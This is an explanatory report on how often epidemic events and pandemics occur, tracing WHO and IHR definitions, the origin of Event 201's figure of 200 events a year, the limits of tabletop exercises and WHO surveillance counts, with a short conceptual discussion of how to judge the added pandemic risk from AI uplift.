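# Base rates of epidemic events with pandemic potential, and their use in judging the risk added by AI

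## What is a base rate, and what counts as an epidemic event?

A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened in the past, per year or per opportunity. Forecasters start with it before considering the details of a particular case. Public health agencies record a few hundred disease events a year, but only a handful of pandemics have occurred since 1900, including the 1918 influenza and COVID-19. To estimate how likely the next pandemic is, forecasters have to work out how often recorded disease events become pandemics.

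The same numbers are now also used to judge how much risk AI adds. If AI can help somebody cause an epidemic, by accident or on purpose, the added risk only makes sense when compared with the epidemics that would have happened anyway. Both uses depend on which events are counted, and the terms for those events are less interchangeable than they seem.

### Base rates and reference classes

A commuter wonders whether tomorrow's train will be late. It was late on 12 of the last 240 working days, so the base rate of lateness is 12/240, or 5%. Those 240 days are the reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate the base rate. But snow is forecast for tomorrow, and the train was late on 4 of the 8 days when it snowed, so the base rate for snowy days is 50%. The snowy days are more like tomorrow, but with only 8 of them, one more late train would have raised the rate by 12.5 percentage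 points. The rate from all 240 days is more stable, but most of those days are less like tomorrow. The forecaster has to argue for one class or the other, because arithmetic can't determine which to use.

The commuter must also decide whether "late" means one minute or twenty. Both problems are harder with epidemics. The reference class "all recorded disease events" has thousands of members, but nearly all of them are unlike a pandemic. The class we care about, "new respiratory viruses that spread around the world", has few enough members to list by name.

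### From outbreak to pandemic emergency

In ordinary use, an outbreak is a sudden cluster of cases in a limited place, such as a school or a district. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, take their definitions of epidemic and pandemic from a standard dictionary of epidemiology. An epidemic is the occurrence of cases "clearly in excess of normal expectancy" in a community or region. Normal expectancy varies by place, so a thousand malaria cases in a month may be ordinary in one province, while ten would be an epidemic in another. A pandemic is an epidemic over a very wide area that crosses borders and usually affects a large number of people. Neither definition contains a threshold or mentions how deadly the disease is.

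An epidemic event is an outbreak, or the threat of one, that a surveillance system has recorded as one entry. The main rules for such records are the International Health Regulations, a legally binding agreement among nearly all countries. The World Health Organization's (WHO) *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), which contains the amended text, defines an event as "a manifestation of disease or an occurrence that creates a potential ...". This definition doesn't require any patients, so a contaminated shipment can qualify. According to the Pan American Health Organization's (PAHO) release *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), the Regulations of 1969 covered six diseases, and later amendments cut the list to cholera, yellow fever and plague. The next full revision extended them to cover any potential international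 emergency.

The duty to report works in two steps. A state first assesses events on its territory with a decision instrument annexed to the Regulations. It then has 24 hours from that assessment to notify WHO of every event that may constitute an international emergency. Four diseases skip the deliberation, and a single unusual or unexpected case is enough: smallpox, polio from wild-type virus, severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), and human influenza of a new subtype. For a second group, which includes cholera, Ebola, yellow fever and pneumonic plague, and for any other worrying event, officials answer four questions:

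- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

A state that answers yes to two of the questions must notify WHO. WHO can also pick up reports from other sources and ask the state to verify them, and the state must then send a first reply within 24 hours. The deadline for notification runs from the assessment, so weeks can pass between the first patient and the notice without a breach. Breaches carry no penalty, since KFF's *The International Health Regulations and the U.S.*, an explainer from a health policy organisation, notes that no mechanism exists to enforce compliance.

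The category above an ordinary event is the public health emergency of international concern, or PHEIC, an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. WHO's director-general decides whether an event qualifies, with advice from an Emergency Committee of experts.

The amendments of June 2024 added a higher level, the pandemic emergency. This is a PHEIC that is caused by a communicable disease and meets all four of these conditions: the disease has spread widely to and within multiple states, it exceeds what their health systems can handle, it causes substantial social or economic disruption, and it requires rapid, coordinated international action that involves whole governments and societies. For each of the first three, a high risk is enough, so the director-general can declare a pandemic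 emergency before there is a pandemic. Think Global Health, an online magazine, has pointed out that the Regulations had no definition of a pandemic when COVID-19 emerged. They still define only the emergency.

The amendments entered into force on 19 September 2025 for most states. They do not bind states that rejected them, including the United States, which did so two months earlier (US Department of Health and Human Services, *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations*, 2025).

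The two emergency labels are an imperfect basis for counting events because each marks a decision by an official who weighs evidence, advice and the views of the affected governments. A base rate of PHEICs therefore partly measures how often officials decide to declare one.

### Pandemic potential

Diplomats are using the phrase "pathogens with pandemic potential" in an annex to the Pandemic Agreement. They aim to finish the annex by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Pandemic potential is a pathogen's capacity to spread between people across many countries, which depends on where the pathogen turns up as well as on the pathogen itself.

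Madhav and colleagues borrow a framework in which the risk of an uncontrollable epidemic rises with how efficiently a pathogen passes from person to person and falls with the probability of detecting it. Efficiency depends largely on biology. Detection depends partly on biology, because people without symptoms are hard to find, and partly on clinics, laboratories and public trust in them. The team therefore concentrates on influenza and coronaviruses, with Ebola and its relatives as a second group. It excludes mosquito-borne diseases such as dengue, because climate limits their range, and bacterial diseases, because treatments exist.

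Travel matters as much as clinics. In 2003 one person with SARS in a Hong Kong hotel infected ten others, and six of them then boarded international flights. Outbreaks followed in Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto within days of Hong Kong's first reported case. The same infection might well have died out in a remote village.

Most recorded events don't meet both criteria. People who fall ill from a tainted food product seldom infect anyone else. An animal virus that infects a farmer usually doesn't spread to other people. Yellow fever needs the right mosquitoes to spread. All of these can be worth recording because the record is meant to give early warning, which requires including many events that lead to nothing more. The classification is also provisional. Madhav and colleagues remark that, not so long ago, HIV would have counted among the diseases unknown to science.

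### Three test cases

If cholera breaks out in a river port and cases exceed the usual number for the season, the outbreak is an epidemic and certainly an event, but notification is not automatic. Where cholera returns every rainy season, officials may answer that the outbreak is not unusual, and notification would then require a yes to two of the other three questions. In a country that had eliminated the disease, a few cases linked to a recent traveller would probably be enough to require notification.

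Cholera is harder to classify because its pandemic potential depends on the setting. Historians count seven cholera pandemics since 1817, and Madhav and colleagues list it among the pathogens that can start very large events, though they do not model it. But the bacterium spreads mainly through contaminated water and food, so an imported case rarely spreads further in a city with sewers, clean water and cheap rehydration treatment. A forecaster who classifies cholera as having pandemic potential without specifying the setting therefore adds many outbreaks to the reference class that could not become a pandemic like COVID-19.

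The single case of new influenza was a resident of Grays Harbor County, Washington, who kept ducks and chickens, developed a fever and a cough in late October 2025, and died 28 days later. *Fatal Human Case of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza A(H5N5)*, by Kibiger, Oltean and colleagues, describes the case as the first known human infection with that subtype. Investigators identified about 135 exposed people, and every influenza test among them was negative. WHO's *Avian Influenza A(H5N5)* (2025) reports that WHO received notice on 15 November and had no evidence of spread between people.

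The single case in Washington was not an epidemic, but it was an event of the most urgent class. It was notifiable without any of the four questions because influenza viruses new to humans have caused several major epidemics per century. There was no evidence that the virus could pass between people, but the entry records the possibility that it could acquire that ability in time.

Ebola fails the test in a different way. On 17 May 2026 the director-general determined that an epidemic of Bundibugyo virus, one of the viruses that cause Ebola disease, was a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) lists eight laboratory-confirmed cases and 246 suspected ones in the Democratic Republic of the Congo at that point, and two confirmed cases in Uganda. In August, with the epidemic growing fast, the director-general again found that it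 did not meet the criteria for a pandemic emergency, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). Six months after the first determination, the event was still a PHEIC, and WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) put the Congolese total at 11,613 confirmed cases, 5,678 of them fatal.

The same virus caused more than 11,000 cases in one country and a single case in others, which shows how much the setting contributes. The table in WHO's *Alert and response* for mid-November lists 20 confirmed cases in Uganda, nine in Kenya, and one each in France and Nigeria. The journalist Stefan Anderson (2026) reports in *WHO: Ebola Outbreak Is a Deadly Regional Threat But Not a Global Pandemic Risk* that eastern Congo, the source of the outbreak, was at war, that samples had to travel 1,700 kilometres to the country's only laboratory able to identify the virus,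 and that the routine tests were designed for a different Ebola virus.

A disease's fatality rate is a poor guide to its pandemic potential. About half of the confirmed patients in Congo died, a far higher share than in any influenza pandemic. But in the simulations of Madhav and colleagues, Ebola and similar fevers cause an average of 26,000 deaths a year worldwide, compared with 2.5 million from respiratory pandemics.

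### From a yearly rate to a probability

A rate and a probability are different quantities. A rate can be 3 or 200 a year, while a probability cannot exceed 1. If events occur at a constant average rate and independently of one another, their number in a year follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of no event at all is exp(−rate). The chance of at least one event in a year is therefore

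p = 1 − exp(−rate)

and the chance of at least one in n years is 1 minus the chance that every one of those years passes without an event:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A figure of 200 epidemic events a year is often used in tabletop exercises, in which officials discuss how they would respond to a scripted crisis. If one event in 10,000 became a pandemic, a proportion assumed here only for illustration, the pandemic rate would be 200/10,000, or 0.02 a year. The chance of at least one pandemic in a given year would then be p = 1 − exp(−0.02) = 0.0198, just under 2%. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one would be 1 − (1 − 0.0198)^50, or about 63%. Multiplying 2% by 50 would give 100%, which is wrong because some half-centuries contain two or three pandemics and others none.

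When the events are those of a given severity or worse, p is called the annual exceedance probability. Its inverse is the return period, the average time between such events, which here is about 50 years. On these assumptions, a pandemic last year does not change the probability of one next year, and 37% of 50-year stretches contain no pandemic.

Neither assumption holds exactly. The rate may change over time, since Madhav and colleagues cite evidence that epidemics of animal origin have become more frequent. This is easy to account for by adding up the rates for each year, which makes the chance of at least one event over the whole period 1 − exp(−sum). Dependence between events is a more serious problem. The United States had confirmed 71 human infections with H5 influenza between early 2024 and the Washington case, but many came from related viruses in the same bird and cattle outbreaks,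 so they were not 71 independent events. When events cluster like this, the simple formula overstates the chance of at least one in a given year and understates the chance of several.

### Origins, baselines and AI

The formulas apply however an epidemic begins, and the Regulations cover disease "irrespective of origin or source", but the origin matters a good deal for forecasting. Natural epidemics mostly start when an animal pathogen infects a person, and nearly all modern pandemics began that way. Accidental epidemics start with an unintended release, such as from a laboratory, and deliberate ones start with an attack. Both kinds are human-caused. Madhav and colleagues exclude them from their model because including them would mean modelling the capabilities of terrorist groups and the safety practices of particular laboratories. Their results are therefore estimates of natural risk, and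 a forecaster who wants the total has to add an estimate of human-caused risk.

AI mainly affects the risk of human-caused events. A large language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces answers, code and plans in response to written requests. Its help with biology causes concern because the knowledge and troubleshooting that speed up a vaccine researcher's work could also let a malicious or careless person attempt work they previously lacked the skill to do.

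The baseline is the risk expected without the technology being assessed. Added risk, also called marginal risk, is the risk with the technology minus the baseline, measured for the whole world over a year. Uplift is the improvement in one person's performance on one task when they get AI help on top of what they already had, such as textbooks and a search engine. A large uplift could add less risk than a small one if far fewer people would attempt the harmful act, so forecasters of AI risk cannot infer added risk from uplift alone.

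## What do tabletop exercises say about frequency?

The tabletop exercise Event 201 was named after an estimate of how many epidemic events occur each year. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, an American research centre, ran it with the World Economic Forum and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation at a New York hotel on 18 October 2019. The centre's web page for the exercise, *Event 201*, gives the recent number of epidemic events as "approximately 200 events annually", so a severe pandemic on top of those would be the 201st.

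Fifteen people from business, government and public health spent three and a half hours leading the response to a fictional outbreak, in front of nearly 130 guests. They included George Gao, then head of China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention, and Avril Haines, a former deputy director of the CIA. In the script, as Pearce reported in *Pandemic simulation exercise spotlights massive preparedness gap* (2019), a SARS-like virus spreads quietly among pig farms in Brazil, then reaches every country. It kills 65 million people within 18 months.

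Less than eleven weeks after the exercise, WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. The cause was a new coronavirus, and stories that the organisers had forecast 65 million deaths spread so widely that Snopes checked them in *Did Health Experts 'Predict' New Coronavirus Could Kill 65 Million People?* The organisers replied on 24 January 2020, in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise*, that they "did not make a prediction" and that the numbers they used for their fictional virus did not resemble those of the real one. After this denial, Nautilus' *The Good and Bad News of a Coronavirus Pandemic Model* repeated the misreading, introducing the 65 million as an estimate from a panel of experts, though one that was "likely far too high".

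The coincidence is weaker evidence of foresight than it looks. SARS in 2003 and Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) from 2012 had already made a coronavirus an obvious choice for a plausible exercise scenario. Exercises are also common. Countries had run 103 simulation exercises by July 2019, according to the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *A World at Risk* (2019). A pandemic that began at almost any time would therefore have followed soon after an exercise, though few were as public as Event 201.

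The only statement about likelihood on the exercise's page is that experts agree it is "only a matter of time" before an epidemic becomes global. This is compatible with almost any base rate. The chance of at least one pandemic passes 86% after nine years if the annual probability is 20%, and after a thousand years if it is 0.2%. Axios' *We should have seen the coronavirus coming* (2020) cited the exercise and called the potential pandemic "utterly predictable", although only the kind of event was predictable, not its date.

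### Tracing the figure of 200

The page gives no source for the figure of 200. An obvious candidate is a report published a month before the exercise by the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent body that WHO and the World Bank convened in 2018. The report gives 1,483 epidemic events in 172 countries between 2011 and 2018, or about 185 a year.

The two projects had people in common. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *2019 Annual Report* (2020) lists both the exercise and a commissioned paper for the Board among the year's work. Gao and Chris Elias, a senior manager at the Gates Foundation, sat on the Board and played in Event 201. The organisers therefore probably knew the Board's number, but they can hardly have learned the figure of 200 from it, because one of them, the World Economic Forum, had published that figure months earlier. On 18 January 2019 the Forum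 announced a white paper on business and epidemics with the claim that the world had seen "nearly 200 epidemic events per year" since 2011 (World Economic Forum, 2019). Ryan Morhard repeated the claim in March in *The global economy is woefully unprepared for biological threats* (Morhard, 2019) and later led the Forum's side of Event 201.

The Forum's announcement and the exercise's page also both give an average annual loss from pandemics of $570 billion, or 0.7% of the world's income. The 200 therefore most likely reached the exercise through the Forum. This is an inference, since none of these documents gives the organisers' source for the figure, and the link between WHO's count and Event 201 cannot be documented.

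The Board's source for its count of 1,483 epidemic events is "unpublished data, July 2019" from WHO's emergencies programme, which readers cannot check. But WHO's *Managing epidemics* (2018), a handbook for its country staff, gives 1,307 epidemic events in 172 countries between 2011 and 2017, an average of 187 a year. The term, the first year and the number of countries all match the Board's, so the Board's count is probably the same series with another year added. The 176 additional events may not all be from 2018, because WHO had marked its 2017 data as incomplete.

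### What WHO counted

The handbook gives the counting rule that the Board's report leaves out. WHO took a list of epidemic diseases, excluded polio, and counted each disease once per country per year, however many outbreaks it caused there. The count included both imported and local cases and used both official and media reports.

Under WHO's rule, an entry counts the same however many people fell ill. In 2015 one traveller brought MERS to South Korea, where 186 people fell ill, and that outbreak was one entry, as was a single imported case in another country. A disease that spreads to many countries produces many entries. Zika accounted for 54 in a single year. The pandemic in the Event 201 script reached every country, so it would have added nearly 200 entries to the year's total, rather than the one its title implies.

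For a forecaster, the mix of diseases in the count matters more than the total. Cholera accounted for 308 of the 1,307 entries. Together with typhoid and shigellosis, two other bacterial diseases that spread mainly where water and sanitation are poor, it made up 38% of the total. The mosquito-borne diseases Zika, chikungunya, West Nile fever, yellow fever and Rift Valley fever made up another 30%. MERS and the influenza viruses on the list, most of them from birds, made up 8%, with 108 entries, or about 15 a year.

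Leaving out mosquito-borne and bacterial diseases, as Madhav and colleagues did, would remove roughly four-fifths of WHO's entries. Some of the year-to-year variation may not reflect disease. Shigellosis entries fell from 29 one year to 4 the next, and a drop that abrupt looks more like a change in recording.

The $570 billion figure has yet another reference class. The Forum's announcement attributes it to Fan, Jamison and Summers, who estimated the yearly cost of influenza pandemics, including a monetary value for the years of life lost. An earlier estimate by a commission on health risks was about $60 billion. The exercise's page therefore puts a count of mostly local outbreaks next to a loss calculated from influenza pandemics, which happen a few times a century. A reader could easily assume that the 200 events cause the loss.

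### Why an exercise cannot produce a frequency

Organisers first pick decisions that officials find hard, such as whether to restrict travel, and then write an outbreak that forces those decisions. Experts model how the disease might spread and kill, using inputs that the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Tabletop Exercises* describes as fictional. During the exercise, facilitators reveal the plot in stages, and the players argue about what to do at each one.

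Event 201 used news broadcasts, briefings by actors playing staff, and moderated discussions. The organisers recorded the broadcasts in advance, so they must have decided much of the pandemic's course before the exercise began.

The exercise assumes that the outbreak happens, so its probability within the exercise is 100%. The organisers bring in a frequency from outside to explain why the subject deserves senior participants' time, and nothing the players do can test it. The same script would have worked if the accepted figure had been 20 or 2,000 events a year, though the title would have been different.

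What an exercise can inform is easier to see from a simple equation:

pandemics per year = epidemic events per year × share of events that become pandemics

The first factor comes from surveillance. The second depends partly on how quickly people detect an outbreak and act on it, and exercises are of some use here. The previous section used an illustrative share of one in 10,000, which gave a return period of about 50 years at 200 events a year. If faster decisions halved that share, the return period would double to about 100 years.

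If cases double every week, a government that hesitates for three weeks faces eight times as many. Real delays can be much longer. According to WHO, Ebola spread in West Africa for more than two months before anyone diagnosed it. Exercises can show why governments hesitate. *Catastrophic Contagion*, from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, describes an October 2022 exercise in which ten current and former health ministers and senior officials, joined by Bill Gates, responded to a simulated epidemic that hit children hardest. They disagreed about whether countries should restrict travel or close schools, although all of them had lived through COVID-19. Their disagreement gives forecasters some reason to doubt that the next outbreak will meet a fast and united response.

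Exercises also help identify the assumptions an outcome depends on. In Clade X, a 2018 exercise, the fictional virus killed 150 million people in 20 months. Business Insider reported that the scenario's creator put the possible toll at 900 million if attempts to make a vaccine kept failing. That one assumption multiplies the deaths by six, which is a good reason to study vaccine development more closely, but the exercise can't be used to estimate how often vaccine development fails. One morning with a dozen invited players and an invented disease also can't be used to estimate how often containment succeeds, which requires data from real outbreaks.

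### Four scenarios compared

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X* exercise put ten prominent Americans, including former senators and officials, in meetings like those a president's security advisers hold. Its stated purpose was to illustrate the decisions needed to prevent a pandemic or limit its harm.

In March 2021 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation in Washington, ran an exercise with the Munich Security Conference. Yassif, O'Prey and Isaac describe it in *Strengthening Global Systems to Prevent and Respond to High-Consequence Biological Threats* (2021). The scenario began with an attack in a fictional country using an unusual strain of monkeypox virus.

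| Exercise | Date | How the outbreak begins | Severity in the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clade X | May 2018 | Attack | 150 million deaths in 20 months |
| Event 201 | October 2019 | Virus from farm animals | 65 million deaths in 18 months |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative and Munich Security Conference | March 2021 | Attack | 270 million deaths in 18 months |
| Catastrophic Contagion | October 2022 | Epidemic in one part of the world | Higher fatality rate than COVID-19 |

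The Center gives no annual probability for any of these scenarios in its descriptions of its three exercises. The scenarios differ in severity because each set of organisers wanted to discuss different things. All four are extreme because ministers would have little to debate in a mild outbreak.

This makes exercises a misleading reference class. Two of the four scripts begin with an attack, as did two earlier exercises by the same group, Dark Winter in 2001 and Atlantic Storm in 2005. If these six scripts were a representative sample, attacks would start most pandemics, but nearly all modern pandemics began with an animal pathogen.

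Events after the Munich exercise resembled those after Event 201. The scenario placed its fictional attack in May 2022, and that month doctors began to find real monkeypox infections in many countries that did not normally have the disease. Rumours spread that somebody had planned the outbreak. The real virus was far less deadly than the one in the scenario.

A scenario in which an attacker has help from an AI model would have the same structure. The writers would decide how capable the model is, who uses it and whether the attempt succeeds. Players could then learn whether officials would notice the attack in time, or whether an AI company would know whom to call. But the writers would be assuming the uplift, and no script can show how many people would actually attempt such an attack.

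### Do vivid scenarios raise the probability people assign?

Adding detail to a script makes it more convincing but less probable. Suppose the chance of a pandemic in a given year is 2%. Suppose also that coronaviruses cause one pandemic in three, one coronavirus pandemic in twenty starts in Brazil, and one in ten of those comes from pigs. These shares are invented. The chance of the full story is then 0.02 × 1/3 × 1/20 × 1/10, or about one in 30,000 per year.

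People often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a simpler event it includes. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 participants, most of them professional analysts (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983). One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. A second group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The second event cannot be more likely than the first, because every case of it is also a case of the first. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The invasion gave a reason for the suspension, which made the story easier to believe.

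Imagining an outcome can have a similar effect even when no cause is added. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine that Gerald Ford had won and others to imagine that Jimmy Carter had. Each group then gave its imagined winner a better chance than the other group gave him, according to *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978).

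*Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), by Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, probably describes the closest experiment to a pandemic exercise. Students read about a fictional illness said to be spreading on their campus. Those who imagined having it with familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, thought they were more likely to catch it. Those who tried to imagine hard-to-picture symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to catch it than students who had only read the description. The ease of imagining the illness raised the estimate, and realistic news broadcasts about a spreading virus make a pandemic very easy to imagine.

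Expertise doesn't seem to do much to stop scenarios from inflating probability estimates. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock had specialists on Canada and Japan work through detailed scenarios for those countries. The probabilities they then assigned to the possible futures added up to more than 100%.

These studies used short written tasks, so they do not measure how much a tabletop exercise changes a minister's estimate, but they give good reason to expect the estimate to rise. To guard against this, players can write down their probability of a pandemic before the exercise, starting from a base rate, and justify any change at the end. If their only new information is a fictional story, they should not change that probability, though they may well revise their view of how their government would cope.

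### The organisers' case

The organisers do not offer their exercises as forecasts. "Our exercises are primarily educational tools," Eric Toner, who led the Event 201 team, says in Contagion's *Johns Hopkins Initiative Hopes to Better Prepare for Pandemics*. He wants policymakers and business leaders to see that a severe pandemic can disrupt a country as much as a national security crisis. Once such a pandemic is under way, Toner told Pearce, "your options are very limited", so leaders have to face the hard choices earlier. Event 201 led to seven joint recommendations on cooperation between governments and companies, which the organisers published in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Call for Public-Private Cooperation for Pandemic Preparedness and Response* (2020). A week later, they had to deny having made a prediction.

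On this view, it may even be good if an exercise somewhat raises officials' estimates of the probability. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board describes "a cycle of panic and neglect" in which governments spend heavily during a threat and forget about it afterwards. If officials in quiet years act as though the probability were zero, a vivid exercise could bring their estimates closer to the truth. It could also lead them to overestimate the probability, and the exercise itself can't show which has happened.

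The better defence is that preparedness rarely needs a precise probability. The Board cites a World Bank estimate that a pandemic as severe as that of 1918 would cost the modern economy $3 trillion. Suppose a programme costs $3 billion a year and would prevent a tenth of that loss, or $300 billion. It pays for itself if the annual probability of such a pandemic is above 1%, so an official who believes the probability is 2% and a colleague who believes it is 4% can agree to fund it. But the risk added by AI could be the entire difference between 2% and 4%, and a frequency borrowed for the title of an exercise is of little help in estimating it.

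## How does surveillance produce a yearly count?

A yearly count of epidemic events depends on several hundred decisions by people at WHO and in health ministries. Someone has to notice a report, judge it worth pursuing, confirm it and enter it in a database. Most reports drop out along the way, so the total depends heavily on which stage is counted.

### From a news item to an event

Analysts at WHO's headquarters and six regional offices look for threats every day. *Global public health intelligence* (Hamblion, Saad and colleagues, 2023) describes their work in four steps: detection, verification, risk assessment and publication.

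The analysts detect events mainly through a system called Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources. It gathers news, social media posts, government web pages and expert blogs, and its language software helps them pick out relevant items. They also receive reports by email from field investigators and partner organisations, and through a warning network for diseases that pass between animals and people. WHO monitors every kind of hazard, so an earthquake or a war can count as an event if it threatens public health across borders.

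Hamblion and colleagues illustrate the process with an invented case. An analyst in Geneva finds an article about unexpected deaths in the north of "country X", where many people have fever, vomiting and diarrhoea. The analyst suspects cholera, looks for other reports of the illness and checks the area's history. Cholera rarely occurs there, and the share of patients dying is high even for cholera. WHO's cholera specialists agree that the report meets their criteria, so it becomes a signal that needs verification. If the details had been less unusual, the analyst could have discarded the report immediately or after watching the situation for a week or two.

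The signal then goes through the regional office to WHO's staff in country X, who ask the health ministry about it. The ministry confirms the outbreak the next day, and the signal becomes an event. WHO can also send a formal request to the national focal point, an office that every state must keep reachable at all times for communication under the International Health Regulations. If a focal point reports an outbreak first, WHO treats it as an event immediately.

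Governments often answer WHO's requests to verify events quickly. In 2020, according to WHO (2022), it asked focal points in the Americas to verify 42 events. It received 26 replies within 24 hours and 12 later, and four requests went unanswered. In Europe, 15 of 17 replies came within a day. The rate of fast replies in the Americas was the highest on record, probably in part because of the urgency of COVID-19. If a government never answers, a real outbreak can be left out of the confirmed total unless WHO or its partners establish the facts themselves.

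WHO listed itself as the initial source for 66% of confirmed events from 2001 to 2020, and focal points and other national authorities for 34%. The 34% understates what African governments contribute, because WHO's country offices there act as intermediaries and are listed as the source.

Once WHO has verified an event, its staff assess the risk with roughly the same four questions that states use to decide whether to notify it. They repeat the assessment whenever new information arrives. Some events, such as those involving several countries or an unknown cause, also get a more thorough rapid risk assessment, which takes two or three days in the invented case. WHO then posts the event on a confidential website for national focal points and, as cases keep rising, publishes a report for everyone else.

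### How many reports become events?

Each month, WHO retrieves 9 million pieces of information and scans 60,000 signals, according to *Data for Global Pandemic and Epidemic Intelligence*, a set of WHO slides from May 2025 (Fitzner, 2025). Its analysts identify about 1,000 signals as relevant, highlight 40 events and verify 35 new ones. At that pace, WHO verifies 420 new events a year (35 × 12).

One outbreak can produce dozens of articles in several languages, and other signals may concern an event that WHO already knows about, so the gap between 1,000 relevant signals and 35 verified events does not mean that 965 signals were false alarms. Analysts use their judgement to narrow the 1,000 signals to 40 events, and the yearly count is sensitive to their choices. If they highlighted 50 events a month instead of 40, and the same proportion passed verification, the count would rise from 420 to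 525 with no additional outbreaks.

The 420 also includes many things that are not epidemics. In June and July 2026, WHO's analysts assessed signals that included a missing radioactive source, counterfeit medicines, a tropical cyclone and a mass death of seals from bird flu.

WHO reported to its governing assembly that it verified 494 public health threats in 2024, or about 41 a month. This is close enough to Fitzner's rounded figure of 35 a month to suggest that both describe the same kind of event.

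More recent figures are much lower. In June 2026, WHO's *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (2026) began to publish the results of each week's screening. In the week of 15 June, analysts verified four new events. The next two issues report five and two, and an August issue reports two. That makes 13 events in four weeks, compared with the 32 expected at a rate of 420 a year. If events were independent, the probability of 13 or fewer would be about one in 10,000, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The weekly figure probably has a narrower definition. It covers events "verified through" WHO's intelligence work, which may leave out those that governments notify directly. Multiplying the four-week total by 13 to get about 170 events a year would be premature until WHO publishes a full year of figures on this basis.

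The numbers for the earlier stages are even harder to compare, because "signal" has at least two meanings. WHO analysed 1.2 million signals in all of 2024, according to its report to the assembly, but screened between 600,000 and 760,000 "raw signals" in each of the four weeks of 2026. Hamblion and colleagues use the word for a report that has already met WHO's criteria. Togami, Griffith and colleagues (2022), in *The World Health Organization's public health intelligence activities during the COVID-19 pandemic response*, define it as "raw data or information with potential acute human health risk", which could describe almost any article about an illness. A rise in signals is therefore not evidence of a rise in outbreaks. Verified events are a better basis for a count because somebody has at least checked each one.

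### The Event Management System

WHO's staff keep their records in the Event Management System, an internal database. They enter an event if it meets any of these criteria:

- A state has notified WHO of it or sent another urgent communication about it under the Regulations.
- WHO has asked a state to verify an unofficial report of it.
- Somebody has requested WHO's assistance with it.
- It could damage WHO's reputation.

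The database is a management tool, which is why its criteria include reputational damage, though that would be odd in a register of disease. WHO says its purpose is to make staff accountable for how they handle events, and it does not list every outbreak in the world.

Because staff create an entry when they ask for verification, the database includes reports that turn out to be nothing. Each event therefore gets a designation. The 7,321 events that staff recorded from 2001 to 2020 divide as follows:

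| Designation | Meaning | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Substantiated | A hazard is confirmed, or human cases exceed the normal level | 5,013 |
| No outbreak | The hazard or number of cases is within normal limits | 1,127 |
| Discarded | WHO expects no international risk | 500 |
| Unverifiable | The authorities gave no information despite WHO's efforts | 341 |
| No designation | The investigation was inconclusive | 304 |
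| Under verification | The investigation is still open | 36 |

Over the 20 years, this comes to an average of 366 recorded events a year, of which 251 were substantiated. The substantiated events are the better series for a forecaster, both because they are real and because the total for all recorded events partly reflects how each WHO regional office keeps records. The African office often leaves out verification requests that don't confirm an event, so 84% of its recorded events are substantiated, compared with 57% in the Americas. PAHO (2024) also warns that differing protocols affect how many events each region records.

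Infectious diseases caused 4,018 of the substantiated events, or 80%. The rest included 266 events of animal origin, 238 disasters, 236 food safety problems, and smaller numbers of chemical accidents and faulty medical products. The infectious events average 201 a year, which matches the title of Event 201 only by coincidence.

A single pandemic can make up a large share of a yearly count. In 2020, WHO recorded 471 events and substantiated 440, of which 241 were COVID-19 and 199 were other events. Staff in some regions opened a new event when COVID-19 reached another country, while staff elsewhere updated an existing one. The Americas also recorded 18 separate events for an inflammatory syndrome in children that followed COVID-19.

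### What WHO publishes

Outside researchers rarely work with the Event Management System, because only WHO's staff have access to it. They use the Disease Outbreak News, a series of public reports that WHO has issued since January 1996. One early report was a single paragraph about cholera in Burundi, while today's reports have seven sections, including a risk assessment and advice.

WHO issues a public notice for only a minority of events. *Disseminating information on acute public health events globally* (Lata, Saad Duque and colleagues, 2024) explains how WHO chooses which events. Staff first decide whether to post the event on the confidential site for states, which usually requires a yes to two of the four questions in the Regulations. They then consider whether the affected country needs international help, whether the public is likely to be interested, and whether information about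 the event is already public.

WHO receives much of its information from governments in confidence, and the International Health Regulations limit when it may pass this on. Even after WHO has told other states about an event, it may inform the public only if other information about the event is already public and people need an authoritative account. An outbreak that journalists have covered is therefore more likely to enter the public record than an equally serious one they have missed.

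The confidential site received 814 new events from 2007 to 2020, or about 58 a year. Public reports are more numerous, but many are updates. Lata and colleagues count 3,022 reports from 1996 to 2022, with a median of 111 a year. The highest total was 206 in 2014, when Ebola was spreading in West Africa. The lowest was 38 in 2021, when COVID-19 was killing millions of people. WHO had moved its regular COVID-19 updates to other publications early in 2020, so the number of reports is a poor measure of how dangerous a year was.

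### Datasets built on the public reports

Four research teams have turned the Disease Outbreak News into data, and each made a different choice about what to count.

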